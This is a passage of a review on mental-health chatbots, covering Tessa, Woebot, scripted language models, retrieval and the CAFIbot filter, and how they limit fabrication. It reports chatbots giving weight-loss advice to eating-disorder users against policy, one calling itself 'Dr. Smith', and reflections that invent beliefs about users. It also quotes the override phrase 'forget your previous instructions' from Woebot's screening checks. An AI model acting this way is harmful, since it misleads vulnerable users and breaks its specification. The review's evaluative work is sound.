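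Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that Cass estimated about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over that holiday weekend were unhealthy (*A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders*, 2023). Rauws told The New York Times that the feature departed from its guidelines 0.1% of the time, which is the same proportion. If both figures come from the same count, the second is too low, because the 25,000 messages presumably include users' messages and Tessa's scripted lines. If the feature wrote only a tenth of the messages, 1% of its answers were unhealthy.

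Most of this advice wasn't fabricated. The Wall Street Journal reported that losing one to two pounds a week could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. But the advice was wrong for Tessa's users and violated NEDA's policy, so the case is evidence about whether a chatbot follows its specification, not whether its statements are true. Rauws said the feature drew only on authoritative sources and added disclaimers. Those safeguards could have worked as intended and still let the advice through, because even reliable weight-loss advice is wrong for someone with an eating disorder.

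Sharp and colleagues conclude more generally that results for one version of a chatbot may not hold after an upgrade. The trial had tested a fixed set of lines. Once the software could write its own answers, neither the trial nor the clinicians' approval covered what it might say.

### Woebot with and without a language model

Woebot's makers added generative features in a more controlled way and compared the new version with the scripted one. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 160 American adults to one of the two versions for two weeks in autumn 2023. It excluded people who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. Most of the generative features used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, now several generations old.

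Both versions asked users how they felt and why, helped them to question negative thoughts, and kept a gratitude journal. In the generative version, each message went through several checks:

1. A classifier looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or recent action of that kind. If it found any, the program didn't send the message to the language model and offered the user a list of helplines.
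2. A second classifier looked for gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The program steered these users back to the exercise.
3. The program put the remaining messages into a structured prompt with rules that clinicians had helped to develop. The model was not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions. If it couldn't answer, it was to apologise and repeat its request.
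4. Microsoft's hosting service screened the prompt and the reply for categories such as hateful, sexual and violent content and self-harm.
5. The program checked that the reply had the required format and contained no word from a banned list.

None of these steps compares a reply with a source or with what the user said earlier. A made-up statistic in polite language and the right format would pass all five. The design probably did reduce fabrication by limiting the model to short exchanges about the user's own thoughts and feelings, which gave it little reason to state medical facts.

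| Outcome | Generative version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 | 79 |
| Satisfaction (maximum 32) | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end (maximum 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems the chatbot described correctly | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Users with at least one message flagged as concerning | 25% | 17% |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

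The trial was too small to test differences between the groups, and two weeks is very short for therapy. The largest gap was in how often the chatbot understood the user's problem. After a user described a difficulty, the chatbot summarised it and asked whether it had understood, and the researchers counted how often the user agreed. The scripted version was wrong in 31% of cases and the generative version in 2%. These mistakes are the closest the trial comes to measuring false statements in both versions, though they aren't quite fabrications, because the chatbot was asking rather than asserting.

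After the trial, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies. A reply failed if it gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. None failed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, or higher if failures cluster in a few users' conversations.

The reviewers did not count fabricated content, but Campellone and colleagues conclude that "no safety-related model 'hallucination' occurred", and Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, wrote on Woebot Health's website that the team "saw none". The review can't support either statement if hallucination means a false claim. A false claim such as "Eight in ten people feel better after this exercise" would have passed the review because it is not advice, a diagnosis, an insult or off topic.

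The reviewers did note four other undesirable replies, so they might have recorded an obvious fabrication if they had seen one. Three of the replies were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth told a user who had said only that they were hungover that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This assumption about the user is the closest thing to a fabrication that the study reports.

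All the researchers worked for Woebot Health, and no outside group checked their coding. The trial also can't show which of the five checks mattered. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing them one at a time in a future study.

### The cost of fixed lines

A scripted chatbot can answer only the questions its writers expected. When Tessa advised users to eat according to their hunger, one user asked whether that meant eating when hungry or having three meals and two snacks a day, "Because those aren't the same". Tessa replied with a picture of a hunger scale. When another user asked how to carry out a suggestion, Tessa replied that it didn't know yet and repeated the suggestion. A language model would have answered both questions, though its answers might have been wrong.

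Writing and maintaining the lines also takes work. Seven reviewers spent up to 60 hours in total reading Tessa's transcripts over six months, and the team held eight one-hour meetings about them. These figures cover only eight conversations and exclude the time spent writing the script and making the changes. Chan and colleagues warn that the possible errors multiply as conversations become longer and more complex, so a broader chatbot would need far more work. CBS News reported that Woebot Health employed a team of writers, who revised their questions and answers in weekly video meetings.

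Users may not mind being misunderstood. People who used the scripted Woebot were about as satisfied as those who used the generative version, although the scripted one misread nearly a third of their problems. Darcy reports that most users of the scripted version thought they had the generative one. She suggests that users find it empathetic when a chatbot asks whether it has understood, even if it hasn't.

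Fixed lines also don't clearly make a chatbot less helpful. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, combined 15 studies and found that rule-based chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. The estimate for chatbots based on language models was larger, 0.41, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which includes both substantial harm and very large benefit. It is therefore unclear from these data which kind works better. Sun and colleagues have since compared fixed lines with a compromise, in which a language model follows the experts' script but generates the wording.

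Woebot Health retired the Woebot app on June 30, 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting US Food and Drug Administration requirements, which were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether scripted lines work.

Wysa is still available, but Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reviews it among apps that use generative AI and rates it an unacceptable risk for teenagers. In the organization's tests, it celebrated purging and rapid weight loss. The scripted Wysa had done something similar in the BBC's test eight years earlier, so moving away from pre-written lines didn't solve this problem.

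Rule-based chatbots are still used for eating disorders, the field where Tessa failed. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (2025) describes one that delivers a single 30-minute session to people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. Another, JEM, offers education about body image in Australia and Canada. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) reports that users who answered a survey about its first six months were highly satisfied. Both chatbots cover a narrow subject, so their lists of lines are short enough for clinicians to check.

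## Can a language model follow a therapist's script?

A language model can follow a therapist's script closely if the script is part of its instructions. In the most direct test so far, GPT-4o asked 96% of the questions that experts had written for it, while a chatbot that could only send stored lines asked 99%. But the studies of scripted language models didn't count invented claims, so the idea that a script reduces fabrication is an inference, and parts of it are unsound.

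### Asking questions in a clinical order

In *ProKnow*, an early attempt, Roy, Gaur and colleagues (2023) wanted a language model only to ask follow-up questions that would help a clinician assess depression or anxiety, without offering advice or a diagnosis.

Roy and colleagues started from two standard questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, which together have 16 items. For each item, they collected related questions that people type into search engines, and psychiatrists decided which ones were relevant and in what order a clinician would ask them. For nervousness, the order is whether the patient feels nervous, how often, what might be causing it, what the patient has tried, and what other symptoms the patient has. The researchers measured the psychiatrists' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.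 Kappa for relevance was about 0.72 in the first round, which the researchers considered too low. The senior psychiatrist then wrote guidelines based on a structured interview for DSM-5 diagnoses, and kappa rose to about 0.81.

The program gives each candidate question four scores and asks the one with the highest total:

1. how likely the language model is to produce the question after the previous one
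2. whether this type of question comes next in the psychiatrists' order
3. how closely it resembles concepts in a mental-health knowledge base
4. how well its words match a "safety lexicon", a list of terms that clinicians associate with anxiety or depression

Roy and colleagues report that this made the questions 89% safer. They count a question as safe if its words appear in the lexicon. For a patient who had lost interest in things, one model without the four scores proposed "Did you check your dopamine?" With the scores, it proposed asking how long the patient had struggled with the lack of interest. The second question is clearly better, but the first counts as unsafe only because "dopamine" isn't in the lexicon.

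The improvement is also partly circular, because the program selects questions using the same property that is used to measure the improvement. When Roy and colleagues added the scores one at a time to T5, a small language model, the average number of unlisted terms per question stayed at 2.5 until they added the lexicon score, which reduced it to 0.2. A question with no unlisted terms can still contain a fabrication. "Prozac" and "panic attacks" are both in the lexicon, so "Has Prozac stopped your panic attacks yet?" should score well even if the patient has never taken Prozac.

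The measure wouldn't reveal a mistake in the list either. The paper's printed sample lists "melancholy" and "feeling blue" under anxiety and "terrified" and "panicky" under depression, so the labels seem to be swapped.

The result for order is more convincing. Ordering errors fell by about 96%, though Roy and colleagues still found problems in 18% of the output. For example, the program sometimes treated "Do you feel nervous?" as a question about frequency. If ProKnow does reduce fabrication, the most likely reason is that the program only asks questions, which contain few factual claims.

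### One section at a time

In a therapy session, a chatbot has to ask questions in order, but also explain exercises, react to answers and move on at the right time. Wasenmüller and colleagues treat each section of their script as a state. The chatbot is always in exactly one section, and the script lists the sections it may enter next.

Their test script has eight sections, adapted from a chatbot that psychologists developed for stress during the COVID-19 pandemic. After the greeting, the chatbot asks how the patient is. The patient can explore a problem first or go straight to choosing a CBT exercise. The three exercises are recording and questioning a thought, planning activities, and relaxation. All three lead to a summary and a goodbye.

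On each turn, the chatbot checks whether the current section is finished, chooses the next one if it is, and then replies.

Wasenmüller and colleagues give the model instructions for each section rather than each message, so it has some freedom within a section. It can change the order of the tasks, skip a question the patient has already answered, or respond to an unexpected remark and then return to the script. The system also records its decisions, which a clinician can inspect later.

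They tested two versions in 2024, both with GPT-4o-mini. One used a single model for all three steps, and the other used a separate model for each step. Each version held 50 conversations with simulated patients. GPT-4o-mini also played the patients, who were based on five published case examples. GPT-4o was the LLM judge for the first two measures in this table.

| Measure | One model | Three models |
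|---|---|---|
| Sections that were complete when the chatbot moved on | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| Section changes after which the reply fitted the conversation | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| Section changes that the script allowed | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| Average time per turn | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Wasenmüller and colleagues don't trust the first row, which, taken literally, means that the chatbot left most sections unfinished. They read the conversations in question and found no case in which the chatbot had clearly failed to complete its instructions. The judge had objected, for example, that the chatbot didn't explicitly ask whether the patient had more questions, or didn't wait for the patient to confirm a summary. In most of these cases, the chatbot had departed slightly from the script to respond to the patient or keep the conversation flowing. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about which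 version completes its sections better.

This explanation is plausible, but the requirement the judge applied is in the script, which includes asking whether the patient has questions. Skipping that task in a greeting does little harm, but the same looseness about a question on suicide would be dangerous. The people who overruled the judge also have a commercial interest in the method. Robert Wasenmüller co-founded and runs Aury, which develops a mental-health chatbot. Kevin Hilbert and Christoph Benzmüller advise Aury, and Hilbert has virtual stock options in it. An independent clinician would need to read the conversations to settle the matter.

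The other two rows are easier to interpret. Each version changed section about 290 times, so roughly 9 of the single model's changes and 36 of the three-model version's led to an incoherent reply. In the three-model version, a separate model supplies the new instructions, and the model that writes the reply tends to follow them immediately and ignore what the patient just said. In one case, it asked how the patient was doing after the patient had already answered that question.

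The three-model version kept to the permitted moves more often. This is the most reliable of the three measures, since the script defines which moves are allowed. But over 80% of the forbidden moves across the two versions were the same one, from choosing an exercise to ending the session, almost always after the simulated patient had rejected the exercises or asked to stop. The script had no route for a patient who refuses. A chatbot that broke the rule at that point probably treated the patient better than one that followed it, and the remedy is to add this route to the script.

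Simulated patients can't show whether a scripted chatbot helps anyone. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a related design on real users. Its chatbot, overit, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and leads users through four phases in a single conversation of about 20 minutes. One request to the model produces the reply, using only the current phase's instructions. A second checks the last three exchanges against five milestones, such as whether the user has expressed a limiting belief ("I'll never find love again"). The chatbot changes phase mainly after a set number of turns, but it can't leave the second phase until the check has found a limiting belief.

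The trial enrolled 254 adults, of whom 171 answered the survey a week later. From a starting average of about 36, breakup distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in a group that only filled in surveys. After a month, the difference between the groups had shrunk from 5.6 points to 2.6. A scripted language model can apparently help people, at least for a while. But the comparison group had no chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the script from the effect of talking to Claude. Because the outcome was distress, the trial also doesn't show whether Claude followed the script or whether what it said was true.

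### A script in the prompt or in the training

Sun and colleagues asked whether language models still need experts' scripts. Fifteen research associates, each with at least a bachelor's degree in clinical or health psychology, wrote 1,876 lines on 26 topics. The lines form trees that branch after each question according to the kind of answer the user gives.

All of this material is meant to help people become more physically active. Topics include bad weather, sleep, supportive friends, and rigid rules such as "I should exercise every day". The script's writers had training in psychology but weren't necessarily practising clinicians, and the script doesn't cover medication, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Results for such a script may not carry over to conversations where fabrication is most dangerous.

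The first study, with 43 people, compared four chatbots in varying order:

- The **rule-based** chatbot sent the experts' lines as written.
- The **unaligned** chatbot was GPT-4o with a short instruction that named the therapy and the topic and defined the topic.
- The **fine-tuned** chatbot was GPT-4o after further training on the script, in which it learned to produce the experts' next line from the conversation so far.
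- The **prompted** chatbot was GPT-4o with all the branches for the topic in its instructions.

Sun and colleagues call the last two Script-Aligned Generation. The prompted version uses a technique called Tree-of-Thoughts. The model has to find its place in the tree, compare the options at the next level, choose one, and look further down only along that branch. The printed instructions leave this search to the model. They also instruct the model to adapt if no branch matches what the user wrote, while staying close to the script.

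| Chatbot | Expert questions asked | Topics brought to a natural end | Perceived motivational interviewing (1–5) | Perceived empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.81% | 100% | 3.13 | 2.53 |
| Unaligned | 12.62% | 85.71% | 3.13 | 2.99 |
| Fine-tuned | 70.24% | 71.43% | 3.31 | 2.94 |
| Prompted | 96.42% | 97.62% | 3.74 | 3.07 |

The unaligned chatbot's 12.62% shows that GPT-4o doesn't generate the experts' questions from the topic alone. It isn't a failure to follow instructions, because the model was never given the questions.

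The difference between fine-tuning and prompting is more informative. The fine-tuned model received the same short instruction as the unaligned one, so it had to reproduce the script from its training, while the prompted model had the script in its prompt at every turn. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning also made the model less able to handle questions outside the script. Their result comes from one training method and one small collection of dialogues, and training that rewards a model for meeting clinical criteria may work differently.

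Users' ratings are a poor substitute for these counts. People gave the rule-based and unaligned chatbots the same average score for motivational interviewing, although the rule-based chatbot asked nearly all the expert questions and the unaligned one asked about an eighth of them. Users rated their agreement with sentences such as "The chatbot helped me feel hopeful about changing my behavior." Their answers may be useful, but they aren't a clinician's judgment of whether the chatbot followed the method.

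The paper's abstract also overstates the benefits of script alignment as a whole. It reports that the aligned models did significantly better than the other chatbots on empathy, relevance and adherence to therapeutic principles. This is mostly true of the prompted version, although its lead over the rule-based chatbot on relevance was not significant. The fine-tuned version beat the rule-based chatbot only on empathy, as did GPT-4o without a script.

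### A shorter script

Writing a whole tree is slow, so Sun and colleagues also tried giving the model only part of it. Sun and colleagues published the result in October 2025 as Script-Strategy Aligned Generation. The experts supply the topics, the questions and, if they wish, the advice. The model manages the order and writes everything else, in two steps:

1. A first request predicts which strategy suits the next reply: asking a question, giving advice, reflecting what the user has said, or some combination.
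2. A second request writes the reply. For a question or advice, the model is meant to fetch an expert's line and paraphrase it. For a reflection, it composes freely.

Suppose a user writes, "I'd walk more, but I'm exhausted after work." If the first step predicts a reflection, the model might write, "By the evening you have no energy left." If it predicts a question, the model looks for one in the experts' list and adapts the wording.

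The first step is far from reliable. On a public collection of motivational interviewing dialogues, GPT-4 predicted the labelled strategy 50% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4o did so 63.6% of the time. On a harder collection, where one message can combine several strategies, the figures were 33.6% and 47.2%. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because more than one strategy may be reasonable at a given point. They are probably right about most moments in a conversation about walking, but in other settings, offering a reflection when the chatbot should ask a safety question is an omission.

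Sun and colleagues' description of the second step is also incomplete. The prompt they print for it has places for the conversation, the strategy and the topic, but none for the experts' questions or advice, so it is unclear how the model received the expert text and how closely the paraphrases followed it.

The second study lasted ten days and had 21 participants. Each person used the rule-based chatbot for five days and a language-model version for the other five. One group's language model had the full script in its prompt, and the other group's had the shorter one. The two versions scored almost the same, for example 3.54 and 3.70 for empathy and 3.83 and 3.90 for motivational interviewing, and none of the differences was significant. But with only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Sun and colleagues also don't report what share of the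 expert questions the shorter version asked, which was the best measure of adherence in the first study.

The shorter script has 704 lines (501 questions and 203 pieces of advice), 37.5% of the original 1,876. The researchers didn't measure working time, and they acknowledge that fewer lines are only indirect evidence of less work. The questions and advice may well have been the hardest lines to write.

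Other researchers have kept the idea of choosing a strategy before writing. In *Move by Move* (2026), one version of an AI therapist must choose at least one of 11 therapeutic moves before every reply.

### From following the script to telling the truth

A script seems likely to reduce fabrication. If the model stays close to a line that experts have checked, its reply will usually be as accurate as the line. A script also limits the conversation to a few subjects, which probably helped the generative version of Woebot too.

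Scripts can also make chatbots write less. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) gave 66 Farsi speakers one of three GPT-4o-based chatbots each for eight days. The first followed a therapy script with 12 states, the second had the same instructions in a single prompt, and the third had no therapeutic guidance. The chatbot with states sent more messages, but they were much shorter, averaging 230 characters compared with 409 and 635 for the other two. Multiplying average length by the number of messages gives about 4,800 characters per user, compared with 6,000 and 6,200.

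Less text means fewer opportunities for error, but the difference is only about a fifth. It could also mislead an evaluator who counts false replies, because a chatbot that spreads the same claims over twice as many messages will have a smaller share of false replies. Elahimanesh and colleagues didn't count false statements. Of the qualities users rated, only naturalness differed significantly between the chatbots. The version with states also had a long-term memory and a different way of choosing exercises, so the script may not have been the cause.

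A chatbot can follow its script and still say something false, most clearly when an instruction specifies what to do but leaves the facts to the model. In the first section of the script that Wasenmüller and colleagues used, the chatbot has to give its name and explain that it is an AI therapist. In both conversations they print, it begins, "Hello! I'm Dr. Smith, your AI Therapist." The instruction doesn't mention a doctorate. The title may have come from the model or from elsewhere in the prompt, but no such doctor exists, and the sentence would still pass a check of whether the chatbot introduced itself. It is the same kind of invention as the claims to a licence that Hussain and colleagues collected, though the words "AI Therapist" make it less misleading.

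Users also ask questions that the script doesn't cover. A rule-based chatbot can't answer them, which is frustrating but safe. The prompted chatbot that Sun and colleagues built answers them and then returns to the script. Participants liked this, and one wrote, "It can understand my specific questions and give correct answers." Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. If someone asked whether brisk walking is safe with a particular heart medicine, the experts' script wouldn't help, and the model would answer from its general training. The chatbot could still ask every expert question afterwards and score 100% for adherence.

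Shortening the script increases the amount of text that nobody has checked. Experts wrote all 1,876 lines of the full version. The shorter version removes 1,172 of them, and the model writes reflections and other connecting text in their place. Sun and colleagues let the model write the reflections because they consider them less risky than questions and advice. This makes sense for medical facts, since a reflection rarely contains a dose or a statistic. But a reflection is a statement about the user, so the model can still fabricate one.

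Motivational interviewing encourages therapists to go beyond what the client has said. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simple reflections, which repeat or rephrase the client's words, from complex ones, which add a relevant inference or guess. If a smoker says that cigarettes help at work, "Your job is stressful" is a complex reflection. A good therapist offers it tentatively and watches the reaction. From a chatbot it may come across as a fact, and a word like "perhaps" can determine whether it is a helpful guess or a fabrication. The paper's chatbot, MIBot, asked "Did that make sense?" after most reflections, which at least gave the user a chance to object.

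Some scripts make such guesses more likely. Overit's instructions require the model to identify at least one limiting belief before it moves on. A user who is merely sad may not have one, and the model can most easily comply by reading one into what the user wrote. Menzel and colleagues quote a participant who was impressed that the chatbot had linked their loneliness to a wall they had put up themselves, and who evidently found this true. Another user might accept a similar explanation that was wrong, and the milestone check would count both conversations as progress.

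The best available evidence on the quality of free reflections comes from a later version of MIBot. In *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024) took 50 conversations with smokers in which the questions were scripted. They had GPT-4 write 150 reflections connecting the smoker's latest answer to earlier ones. Three raters found 132 of the reflections (88%) acceptable, and the other 18 each had at least one disqualifying flaw.

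Not all of these flaws were fabrications, but a 12% flaw rate is still high for the part of the reply that a shorter script leaves to the model. If each conversation has three reflections and flaws occur independently, about a third of conversations would contain at least one flawed reflection. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the method needs an automatic checker to remove flawed reflections. Current models may well do better than GPT-4, which is old, but the studies of newer scripted chatbots didn't rate individual reflections this way.

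Expert ratings don't necessarily fill the gap. In *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (2024), an earlier paper by Sun and others, six experts rated generated replies on criteria such as fit with the chosen strategy, fit with the conversation and quality compared with a human therapist. A reply would presumably lose marks for fit with the conversation if it misstated something the client had said, but also if it was merely awkward, so readers can't tell from the score which problem it had.

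A direct test would take little extra work. The 43 people in the first study by Sun and colleagues each talked to all four chatbots about the same kind of subject, so annotators could count the false statements in those transcripts and compare the counts with the share of expert questions asked. The rule-based chatbot would provide a baseline for errors in the experts' own lines.

The results for MIBot suggest that developers could leave out the freely generated text with a modest loss of benefit. Brown and colleagues tested four versions on separate groups, 349 smokers in total. In one version, smokers answered five scripted questions and received only "Thank you" after each reply. The others added reflections generated by GPT-2, a much older model. A week later, smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by 1.0 point on an 11-point scale with the questions alone, and by 1.2 to 1.3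 points with reflections. Users also found the two later versions more empathetic, and only the most elaborate version significantly increased how important quitting seemed to them and how ready they felt. The groups weren't randomised, so small differences may reflect who took part. But most of the gain in confidence came from the scripted questions, which clinicians could review in advance and which leave the chatbot almost no opportunity to fabricate content.

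## Can a chatbot be limited to what an approved text says?

A chatbot can take most of its statements from an approved text, but no current method guarantees that it adds nothing of its own. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program finds relevant passages in the approved text and gives them to the language model along with the user's question. In studies of cancer information and prescription checks, RAG removed most of the fabricated content. Tests of mental-health chatbots have mostly measured outcomes other than fabrication, such as whether the chatbot kept to its source or indicated when it departed from it.

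### From question to cited answer

A script mainly controls what a chatbot does, whereas a knowledge base supplies facts. Suppose a clinic has approved a set of leaflets and a user asks, "Can I drink while I'm on sertraline?" A typical program works in four steps:

1. Before release, it cuts the leaflets into passages. Oh, Kim and Choi (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps*, used passages of 220 words, each overlapping the next by 40.
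2. When the question arrives, it looks for the passages that fit best. A keyword search counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones such as "sertraline". A vector search turns every text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, so it can match "drink" to a passage about alcohol.
3. It puts the best few passages into the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them.
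4. The model writes the reply and, in some designs, names the passage behind each statement so that a person or another program can compare the two.

A passage about alcohol and sertraline makes some continuations more likely, but the model can still use what it learned in training. The instruction to use only the passages also works by making some continuations more likely. The model usually follows it, but none of these four steps blocks a sentence that came from somewhere else.

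### Where invention can still enter

A chatbot that searches an approved text may retrieve the wrong passage. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, gave a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini a European heart guideline and asked it the same question 100 times, about drugs that prevent blood clots after bypass surgery. When the question came first, 5 of the 100 answers contained something that the retrieved passages didn't support. When it came after ten other questions and answers, 40 did. The search also took the earlier conversation into account, and in these later attempts it returned a passage about patients who had received a stent instead of a bypass.

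One of the unsupported answers gave a drug combination a "Class IIb, Level B" recommendation. The same label appears in the stent passage, attached to a recommendation for different patients, so the model may have copied it from there. GPT-5 checked each answer only against the retrieved passages, so a correct statement from the answering model's memory would also have counted as a hallucination. The 40% is therefore the rate of unsupported answers, which can include correct ones.

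A model given the right passage can still overstate it, for example by turning "can help you regulate your mood" into a claim to cure depression. It can also add details. If a leaflet tells readers to see their doctor before stopping an antidepressant, the chatbot might repeat that advice and add that most people taper over four weeks. A citation at the end of the sentence would then seem to support both statements. *A Conversational Agent for Providing Personalized Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) Support* describes a review of 60 answers from an HIV prevention chatbot by its developers. The most frequent faults included use of the model's own knowledge and poor retrieval for questions that depended on context.

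When the knowledge base has no passage on a subject, the chatbot must either decline or answer from its training. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, describes chatbots that handle this differently. TeaBot, which helps users question their thoughts, can abstain when its confidence is too low. Ana rephrases verified content when it finds some but still allows flexible conversation, which leaves more room for fabrication.

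### A schizophrenia manual and its filter

Waaler and colleagues built the chatbot CAFIbot to catch such errors before the user sees them. Its knowledge base is *Learning to Live With Schizophrenia*, a manual of about 12,000 words. GAMIAN-Europe, an organisation that represents patients, produced it in consultation with people with schizophrenia, their families and health professionals.

Waaler divided the manual into 28 sections and described each one briefly, with guidance from a colleague experienced in psychiatry research. The chatbot's prompt always includes these descriptions. GPT-4 uses them to choose sections without a separate search program, usually requesting one or two before it answers. Ordinary software inserts the text and later removes any section that the chatbot isn't citing. The method works less well when the answer is spread over several sections or when the user's wording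 differs greatly from the description.

Each draft then goes through what Waaler and colleagues call a critical analysis filter. They first tried to cover all the criteria with one LLM judge, but found that judges agreed better with humans when each had a narrower task. They ended up with three:

- One compares the reply with the section it cites.
- One looks for unsupported claims in replies without a citation.
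- One checks that the chatbot has kept an appropriate tone and hasn't taken on another role, such as therapist.

These judges run on GPT-3.5, which is cheaper than GPT-4, and each returns "accept", "warning" or "reject". If any of them returns a warning or rejection, a second layer of GPT-4 judges reviews the draft and explains its decision. After a warning, the chatbot receives the criticism as a reminder for later replies. After a rejection, another copy of GPT-4 also rewrites the draft. It might add a sentence telling the user to verify the information with a therapist.

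Using two layers saves money, but GPT-4 never reviews a draft that all the GPT-3.5 judges accept, so any error they miss reaches the user. LLM judges are generally poor at spotting fabrication. Checking a reply against a passage should be easier than judging its truth from memory, but Waaler and colleagues did not measure how many unsupported replies the GPT-3.5 judges accepted.

### When does a passage support a reply?

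A judge that checks whether a passage supports a reply needs a definition of support. Waaler and colleagues gave up strict logical entailment because the manual relies on readers' common sense. For instance, it recommends a healthy diet without defining one, so under strict entailment the chatbot couldn't tell a user that vegetables are healthy.

Their looser definition allows a reply to combine the text with common knowledge. A sentence about exercise and mood can support a reply that exercise could help with depression, because the only missing step is the common knowledge that depression affects mood. Common knowledge doesn't justify going further and claiming that exercise is a cure.

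The chatbot may also make a statement that the manual doesn't support if the statement is what the team calls safe, relevant, honest and responsible. To be honest, the chatbot must admit the lack of support, and to be responsible, it must advise the user to verify the statement. A safe statement is uncontroversial and avoids sensitive topics such as suicide or depression. Because the reply about exercise mentions depression, it is acceptable only if the manual supports it.

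The filter's weak point is the term "uncontroversial". Waaler and colleagues reason that models are most reliable on basic facts, which appear often and consistently in their training text, but acknowledge that common misconceptions appear often too. They accept this risk because they expect the resulting errors to be generic and harmless, and they suggest a stricter filter when more is at stake. They would allow some general knowledge in an answer about the benefits of regular walks, but want the chatbot to do little more than repeat the source when a user asks whether to quit their medication.

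### Seventy-two replies

To test the filter, the team switched it off and talked to CAFIbot until it began to drift into a role outside its scope. They did this once each for the roles of diet expert, social interaction expert and social activism expert. From each point, another copy of GPT-4 played the user and asked four more questions meant to draw the chatbot further into the role. The team ran each conversation three times with the filter and three times without it, which gave 36 replies per condition. The results date from May 2024.

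Three raters from the university's computer science department scored every reply from 0 to 4, and the team used the median.

| What the reply does | Points |
|---|---|
| Conveys information that its source supports | 4 |
| Makes an unsupported claim and admits that the source doesn't support it | 2 |
| Makes an unsupported claim and encourages the user to verify it | 2 |
| Omits the admission or the encouragement, but tries to return to a permitted topic | 1 |

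The raters' scores were within one point of each other for 65 of the 72 replies. Without the filter, 3 of 36 replies scored at least 3 points, compared with 29 of 36 with it. The team considered those scores acceptable. (The paper's abstract misprints the 29 as 7 and gives the threshold as 2 points, which 8 replies without the filter and 30 with it reached.) Twenty-six replies scored zero without the filter, and 6 did with it. The chatbot often recovered after a zero, but two of the nine filtered conversations ended with a reply that scored zero.

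These scores don't measure how often the chatbot fabricates, because a reply can earn full marks by admitting that the manual doesn't support it. Suppose CAFIbot had written, "Eating beetroot every day halves the risk of relapse. The manual doesn't mention this, so please check with your doctor." The claim is made up, but the reply would get two points for the admission and two for the advice to check. Sound advice about small talk, however, scores zero if it isn't in the manual and comes without a disclaimer. The scoring covers honesty and responsibility but not the other two conditions, safety and relevance.

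The rewriting step can add such disclaimers, so some of the rise from 3 to 29 may come from better labelling of unsupported claims. The median scores don't show how much. Labelling is useful because it lets users see which statements to check. It is evidence that the chatbot adheres to its specification, but it doesn't show that the statements are true.

An earlier version of the paper, *Prompt Engineering a Schizophrenia Chatbot* (Waaler, Hussain and colleagues, 2024), still used the strict definition of support and had only three conditions for unsupported statements. Both versions describe the same experiment and report the same share of acceptable replies in their main text, so it's unclear which definition the raters used when scoring the replies.

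The conversations also began at points where the chatbot was already drifting, so 3 in 36 is closer to a worst case than to what ordinary use would produce. The team lists as limitations that it tuned the judges' prompts on scenarios that included similar ones, and that Waaler designed both the chatbot and the tests.

A second, smaller test looked for false alarms. GPT-3.5 wrote ten questions that someone newly diagnosed with schizophrenia might ask, and CAFIbot answered them with the filter on. The filter issued a warning about one answer and changed another, and most raters agreed with the criticism both times. This is encouraging, but the filter passed only eight answers, and one that wrongly flagged 30% of sound answers would still pass eight in a row about 6% of the time. The raters assessed only the filter's criticisms, so the test doesn't show whether the filter missed anything in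 those eight. CAFIbot couldn't fully answer some questions, including one about subtypes of schizophrenia, because the manual doesn't cover them.

### Counting fabrications with and without a source

In an early paper on retrieval, *Mitigating Hallucinations Using Ensemble of Knowledge Graph and Vector Store*, Muqtadir, Yousaf and colleagues (2024) combined a vector search with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, such as a disorder and its treatment. They report that the hallucination rate fell from 22% to 5%. The paper's full title mentions better mental-health support, and the graph covers mental health and nutrition, but the three test questions they list are about high blood pressure, the diabetes drug metformin and the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. They also don't report how many questions the percentages are based on, so the result is weak evidence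 for any field and no evidence for mental health.

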